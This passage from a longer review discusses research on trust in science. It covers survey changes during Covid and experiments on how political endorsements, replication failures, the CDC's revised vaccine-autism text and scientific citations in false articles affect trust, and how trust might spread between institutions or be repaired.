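The loss was concentrated among people with little training in science. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of South African internet users, reports from the same research that the loss was greater after severe epidemics and in poor countries with weak medical care. People there may have blamed scientists for a government's failure to get medicine to them, which would be trust transfer. It is equally possible that they judged that scientists themselves had failed to help. The Wellcome answers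 cannot distinguish these explanations, because an epidemic affects the government, hospitals and scientists at the same time, and the survey took place up to several decades later.

Covid seemed at first to raise trust in science. In Germany, about half of adults trusted science and research in the years before the pandemic, with the figure at 46% in September 2019. *An anchor in troubled times* shows that trust jumped in April 2020, held up in May and slipped by November. In *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* (2023), Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues asked more than 2,000 British adults how their own trust in scientists had changed. Reported trust had risen on average, but the gap between the trusting and the distrustful had also widened. The German figures are better evidence of a rise because they come from surveys taken before and after the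 outbreak, while the British ones rely on people's memory of their earlier opinions, which is unreliable.

Trust in politicians and trust in science changed differently in New Zealand after the government announced a strict lockdown in 2020, according to *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown*. Trust in politicians rose immediately among supporters of both the governing Labour Party and the opposition National Party, and stayed high for the next five months. Trust in science rose only gradually, then fell back towards its earlier level, after about three months among National voters and somewhat later among Labour voters.

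Trust in science later fell back while trust in politicians did not. This is evidence against the theory that trust spreads from politicians to the scientists advising them, although the delay fits that theory. A simpler explanation is that people gave politicians credit for the lockdown at once, and gave scientists credit for a while as cases fell.

These rises do not contradict Eichengreen and colleagues, whose respondents were surveyed long after the epidemics had ended. Surveys taken in the first months of an emergency measure trust while people are rallying behind whoever is in charge. For Covid, the comparable group is people who were between 18 and 25 in 2020, and it will take years of surveys to find out whether they trust scientists less than people who were a little older or younger at the time.

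## Experiments on sources, belief and the spread of trust

Nobody can find out what Republicans would have thought of scientists in 2021 if Trump had won the election. An experiment avoids this problem by creating its own comparison group. A computer randomly assigns some people to read about a scandal and others to read something unrelated, and the researcher then asks everyone the same questions. If the groups are large, they will contain similar shares of Republicans, of generally trusting people and of people who always tick high numbers, so these traits can't explain a difference between the groups' answers, as they could in the surveys.

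Researchers can randomly assign the messages people read, but not how much people trust an institution. Suppose an experiment finds that parents who read an article about a university inventing trial data trust the health agency less as a result. The article may have lowered their trust in the university, which then lowered their trust in the agency, or it may have made them think about how easily someone could fake a vaccine trial.

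Most of the experiments below also took place online, in a single sitting. They measure trust minutes after the message, and everyone in the group assigned to read it has done so. If a story lowers trust by 10 points among people who read it, but only one person in twenty does, average trust falls by half a point. Some experiments also compare kinds of participants, such as supporters of different parties. Participants are not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparisons have the same weaknesses as those in a survey.

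### From one journal to all scientists

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 American presidential election. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected trust in science by surveying 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, along with a screenshot and a link. The rest read about *Nature*'s new page design. Both groups also read a reminder that *Nature* is one of the most prestigious journals in the world.

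The table shows how much the endorsement changed trust among the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Trump. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (may be zero) |
| US scientists are informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (may be zero) |
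| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (may be zero) |

Among Trump supporters, the spillover to scientists was 15% of the direct effect on *Nature* for being informed (0.130 ÷ 0.854) and 25% for being unbiased (0.161 ÷ 0.633). Allowing only for the uncertainty in the effects on scientists, the true shares could be anywhere from 3% to 27% for being informed and from 9% to 41% for being unbiased. In the earlier calculation about a university and a health agency, the share was 37%.

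Biden supporters gained little trust in *Nature* and no measurable trust in scientists, so the endorsement reduced trust in science on balance. It also widened the gap between the two sides, from 0.76 to 0.93 standard deviations on whether scientists are informed and from 0.39 to 1.35 on whether *Nature* is informed.

Zhang first asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had. If the message had only put people in a partisan mood, both groups should have reacted about equally, so many of them seem to have learned something from it. Their conclusions are harder to justify, because ratings of *Nature*'s knowledge fell further than ratings of its impartiality, although an endorsement is evidence of the editors' politics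 and gives little information about their knowledge. However, Trump supporters already doubted the journal's impartiality, so that rating had less room to fall.

The survey then offered articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article. The share was 14 points lower among those who had read about it, so the loss of trust affected what people chose to read as well as what they told the researcher. Participants also saw a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. But Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were not significantly less likely to believe it, probably because most of them had made up their minds about climate scientists long before.

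Parts of the design may have inflated the spillover. The questions about scientists copied the wording of those about *Nature*, which invites similar answers, and Zhang reminded the endorsement group about Biden a second time before the climate questions. Zhang also suspects that people treat *Nature* as typical of science as a whole. If so, an endorsement by a less famous journal might not change anyone's view of scientists. Zhang did not question the participants again later, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

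### Park rangers and economists who take sides

The Trump supporters in Zhang's study may have objected to *Nature* endorsing the wrong candidate or to a journal endorsing any candidate. Clark, Isch and colleagues varied the candidate in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* (2023). They invented an organisation called Get Outdoors: Park Rangers of America, because Americans in their earlier survey trusted park rangers and thought them politically balanced. Participants read that the organisation had endorsed Biden, that it had endorsed Trump, or nothing about an endorsement.

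Both endorsements sharply reduced trust in Get Outdoors and willingness to take its advice. They accounted for 29% to 34% of the differences between participants' answers about the organisation, and 6% to 13% of the differences in answers about park rangers in general. These percentages reflect squared effects. In Zhang's units, the effect on all rangers was very roughly a third to three fifths of the effect on the organisation, a larger spillover than from *Nature* to scientists. Few people have firm opinions about park rangers, and in the earlier calculations trust also spread more easily to an institution whose record the parent did not know.

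Participants could also vote to give $100 to Get Outdoors or to one of two other organisations. The table shows the share who chose Get Outdoors.

| | No endorsement | Endorsed Biden | Endorsed Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 63.5% | 52.3% | 12.6% |
| Trump supporters | 72.5% | 33.3% | 54.1% |
| Supporters of neither | 45.3% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

People punished the organisation most for endorsing the other side's candidate, but it lost votes even among supporters of the candidate it endorsed. Those supporters did not lose a significant amount of trust in park rangers in general. Biden supporters in Zhang's study likewise kept their trust in scientists, so in both experiments the spillover came mostly from people who disliked the endorsement.

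In another experiment by the same team, participants were told that an invented society, Economics Professors of America, had asked a former governor to give the main speech at its annual meeting and had then discussed how the governor's party values should shape its research. Trust fell in the society and in economists in general, whether the governor was a Democrat or a Republican. Participants also thought students should be more sceptical of what economists teach. Most conservatives trusted the society less even when the governor was a Republican, and most liberals trusted it less even when the governor was a Democrat.

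Clark and colleagues had also tried real organisations, including the World Health Organization and an association of police officers. The researchers' short statements about political bias mostly failed to change participants' views of how political these organisations were, so the experiments could not test how such a change would affect trust. The causal evidence for spillover to a profession therefore comes from organisations that participants had never heard of. People know almost nothing about Get Outdoors beyond a single endorsement, whereas they already have years of news about the police.

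The team's surveys suggest that the same process might be at work for real institutions, but only weakly. Across 40 institutions, those Americans saw as more political were generally less trusted, with a correlation of −0.76 between the institutions' average scores. Among people rating the same institution, the correlation averaged only −0.28. Averaging inflated the regional figures for conspiracy belief in the same way. People may also call an institution political because they already distrust it.

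### Failed replications

During the 2010s, psychologists repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the original results. Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, no Trust?*, showed that hearing about this lowers public trust in psychology. Trust in psychologists was much lower among participants who read that only 39 of 100 studies had been replicated than among those who read that 83% had. Mede and colleagues describe several similar results, including an experiment by Friederike Hendriks and others in which people who heard that a study had failed to replicate found it less credible and its authors less trustworthy. They add that such effects seem fairly lasting.

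In these experiments, distrust spreads from the studies that failed to the rest of the field. This is mostly reasonable, because if 61 of 100 studies fail, a reader has good grounds for doubting the next one, just as a parent who finds several wrong dates in a guideline has grounds for doubting the others. The experiments are only weak evidence that trust in one institution affects trust in another, because news about psychology mainly changed trust in psychology. A stronger test would ask the same readers about medical research, which uses some similar methods but did not have the same failures.

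### Believing an agency while trusting it less

In November 2025 the CDC changed what its website said about vaccines and autism. The old text stated the scientific consensus that there is no link. The new text said that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and his colleagues tested both texts in an experiment published in *Science* in April 2026.

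The University of Erfurt, one of the universities involved, reports in its summary *New study* that 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought side effects more likely, worried more about safety, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. They also agreed more with ways of thinking typical of science denial, such as picking only convenient evidence, demanding impossible proof and suspecting conspiracies. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Words matter* that the effects were similar whatever the participants' politics.

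Participants moved towards the CDC's new claim while losing trust in the CDC. The doubtful hearer in the earlier model did the same, because she thought the claim unlikely but still gave the agency some credit. Participants who accepted the new text could also have lost trust. It accuses health authorities of ignoring evidence, and the CDC is the best-known health authority in the country, so someone who believed every word would have a reason to distrust the CDC. People who rejected the text and people who accepted it could both have lowered average trust. If the participants who lost most trust also lost most willingness to vaccinate, that would suggest that they had accepted the text.

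These effects may be small. With about 1,000 people in each group, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations counts as statistically significant. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a fifth of a point. But Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) quotes the researchers' paper as saying that "even modest declines in uptake" could cause preventable illness if they lasted and affected the whole population. The experiment measured what people intended just after reading, not whether they were vaccinated. It may also have understated the effect of the change, since some participants in every group had probably already heard of the CDC's new position.

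The experiment isolates the effect of one web page, whereas the polls that recorded the fall in trust in the CDC reflect everything that happened to the agency. The page's new wording could have contributed to that fall, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports a co-author's concern that messages emphasising uncertainty may undermine trust in authorities and science more generally. The study's questions about science denial are suggestive, but they don't test this directly, since someone can demand impossible proof about vaccines and still trust astronomers. The researchers stress that they object to emphasising doubt far beyond what the evidence supports, not to openness about uncertainty.

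### When scientific references support a false claim

O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, tested whether trust in science makes people easier to fool. In their first two experiments, American participants read a false article about an invented "Valza Virus" that the government had supposedly created in a laboratory and then covered up. Some participants, chosen at random, read a version that cited scientists at prominent universities and their studies, while the others read a version that cited activists. A third experiment used articles claiming that genetically modified food causes tumours, partly based on a real study that its journal later retracted. The table shows estimated belief in the articles, on a scale from 1 to 5, for people whose trust in science was one standard deviation above or below the average.

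| Experiment | Trust in science | Article cites scientists | Article cites activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, 532 people | High | 3.77 | 2.90 |
| | Low | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, 472 people | High | 3.48 | 2.83 |
| | Low | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified food, 605 people | High | 3.59 | 2.98 |
| | Low | 3.96 | 3.77 |

Across the three experiments, citing scientists raised belief in false articles by 0.50 standard deviations among people with high trust and by 0.06 among people with low trust, an effect that may be zero. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience. Their figures also support a more favorable view of trust, because people with high trust believed the false articles less than people with low trust in all six comparisons. Trust protected them well when the articles cited activists, but citing scientists removed most of that protection.

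The computer chose which article each person read, but it could not assign their trust in science, and people with high trust differ from others in many ways. The survey also measured trust after people had read the article, which may have affected it. Careless answering could explain part of the pattern too. Five of the eight trust questions were statements critical of science or scientists, so someone who strongly agreed with everything would score 2.5 out of 5 on trust, almost exactly the level that counted as low in the first experiment. That person would also give any article the highest rating, whoever it cited, which would make low trust appear to go with believing everything. Careless answering would not explain the main finding, that scientific references made articles more convincing to people with high trust.

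In a fourth experiment the researchers tried to change how people approached the article. Before reading about modified food, participants listed three examples of people needing to think for themselves, three examples of science benefiting humanity, or three interesting landscapes. Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, average belief was 3.23 after the reminder to think critically, 3.40 after the reminder about science and 3.54 after the landscapes. Only the difference between the critical thinking and landscape groups was statistically significant, and it was about as large whether the article cited scientists or activists.

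Because all the articles in these experiments were false, a reminder that made people suspicious of everything would have looked like an improvement, even though the same suspicion would have done harm if the article had been an accurate report on measles. The reminder about science was also too mild to test the effects of higher trust, since there is no evidence that listing three benefits of science raised anyone's trust in it.

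### If trust rises, do beliefs follow?

*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment with about 1,700 people that produced different levels of trust in science in two randomly chosen groups. Average trust was 5.0 in one group and 4.3 in the other, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. The group with more trust was no more willing to keep its distance from others or wash its hands during the pandemic. It was slightly less willing to wear masks and less willing to be vaccinated (an average of 4.9, compared with 5.3 in the other group).

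In the pandemic surveys, trust in public health authorities had an average correlation of 0.18 with vaccination. If trust in science caused vaccination to that extent, the extra trust from the persuasion should have raised willingness to be vaccinated by about 0.09 standard deviations. Willingness was instead 0.17 lower, and values from 0.07 to 0.26 lower fit the data. This counts against the view that the survey correlation is entirely causal. But a few minutes of persuasion may change how people answer a question about trust without changing the long-held trust that surveys measure. Many people had also already decided about vaccines, perhaps on the advice of a doctor they had trusted for years.

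In March 2024, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak ran a field experiment, reported in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025). They asked people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. A random half followed established news sources, such as the public broadcaster France Info or the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The others followed accounts about cooking, cinema, music or art. Participants could use their phones as they liked, and 3,395 finished the study.

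| Outcome after two weeks | Effect of following news (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the news and journalists | +0.13 |
| Having heard of true news stories | +0.08 |
| Knowledge of current affairs | +0.07 |
| Telling true stories from false ones | +0.06 |
| Feeling informed | +0.01 (may be zero) |

People became better at telling true stories from false ones because they believed more of the true ones, while their belief in false stories hardly changed. The effects are small, as Altay and colleagues point out, but the treatment only added two accounts to the many that people already followed. Trust and accuracy both rose, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, since people who see more news could both learn more and come to trust it more.

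The experiment is also a rare example of trust rising and possibly spreading. Participants came to trust the outlets they followed, and they also trusted the news in general more. Altay and colleagues suggest that people found the outlets better than they had expected and extended that opinion to other journalists. Alternatively, after two weeks of notifications from the same two outlets, participants may have thought of those outlets when a question mentioned "the media". Feelings towards the European Union, the governing party and other parties did not change significantly, so there was no sign of a gain beyond the media, although those questions measured warmth rather than trust.

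Most participants were still following the accounts at the time of the second survey. About half said they were unlikely to stop, but nobody checked whether the extra trust lasted among those who did stop.

### Repairing trust

*Enhancing Trust in Science*, a 2025 review by Chan, lists integrity, openness, independence, competence and nonpartisanship as the main things that affect trust in science. Researchers have tried to restore trust by promising some of these, with mixed results.

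Clark and colleagues tested whether signs of political neutrality would raise trust in their invented society of economists. In one version, the society invited the head of a group that promotes political neutrality, and its board discussed projects to keep politics out of research. Participants thought this version less political than the ordinary one, but it did not increase their trust in the society or in economists. They may have had no particular reason to suspect the society of bias before. In the earlier calculations, too, good news changed the parent's trust less than bad news did, because the parent already expected good news.

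Openness has done somewhat better, depending on how researchers explain it. The conference summary of the replication experiments, *Public Trust in Psychology in Light of the Replication Crisis* (2019), covers five studies with 1,451 people. Three of the studies tried to restore trust, but none succeeded. One told people about open science, practices such as publishing data and announcing a study's plan in advance. Another explained that replications can fail because of "hidden moderators", unnoticed differences between the original study and its repetition. The third told people that replicability had improved.

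*No harm in being self-corrective* describes an experiment by Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens in which people who read about reforms trusted psychology even less, possibly because they were surprised that researchers had not been following these practices all along. Alternatively, participants may have thought the reforms too weak, or reacted to the order of the text, which began with the failures.

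Short texts may also explain too little. *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science* tested this with 390 people, who watched a thorough video about either the crisis alone or the crisis and the reforms. Those who learned about the reforms had more trust in researchers and in current findings, but less trust in past findings. This trust was well placed, since reforms cannot improve earlier experiments. *No harm in being self-corrective* likewise found that researchers who criticised their own work and planned to improve it gained credibility. Scientists seem to judge each other similarly, since those who reported their own errors did not lose citations after a retraction.

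*Trust in institutions*, a research plan by Briscese and Grignani, reports an experiment run during the pandemic. They asked Americans how many people had died of Covid in their state and in the country, and offered a random group a link to the CDC's figures, without asking them to trust the agency. That group spent 16 seconds longer on the question and was 12 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, compared with a base of 31%. Three months later, the group still trusted the CDC more. Most of the gain came from people who got their news mainly from Republican-leaning sources. Because of the three-month follow-up, this is better evidence that such effects last than any of the one-off experiments. It also suggests that some people distrust an agency partly because they have never used anything it produces.

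The plan describes a follow-up that could test for spillover. About 1,600 people would answer a question about their local air quality or about the Environmental Protection Agency, some of them with a link to the agency's website. They would then rate the agency, the CDC and the tax authority. Briscese and Grignani include the last two, which the links don't mention, as a placebo to check whether people distinguish between institutions. If trust in those two also rose, that would be positive spillover from a good experience.

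The follow-up would probably miss a spillover like the one in Zhang's study, which was a fifth of the direct effect. With about 530 people in each group, the follow-up can reliably detect a change of 0.35 points on its seven-point trust scale. If the direct effect were exactly that large, trust in the other agencies would rise by only 0.07 points. Detecting an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, or about 13,000 in each group. Most experiments on raising trust have a few hundred, so when they find no gain elsewhere, a spillover as large as Zhang's could still have occurred.
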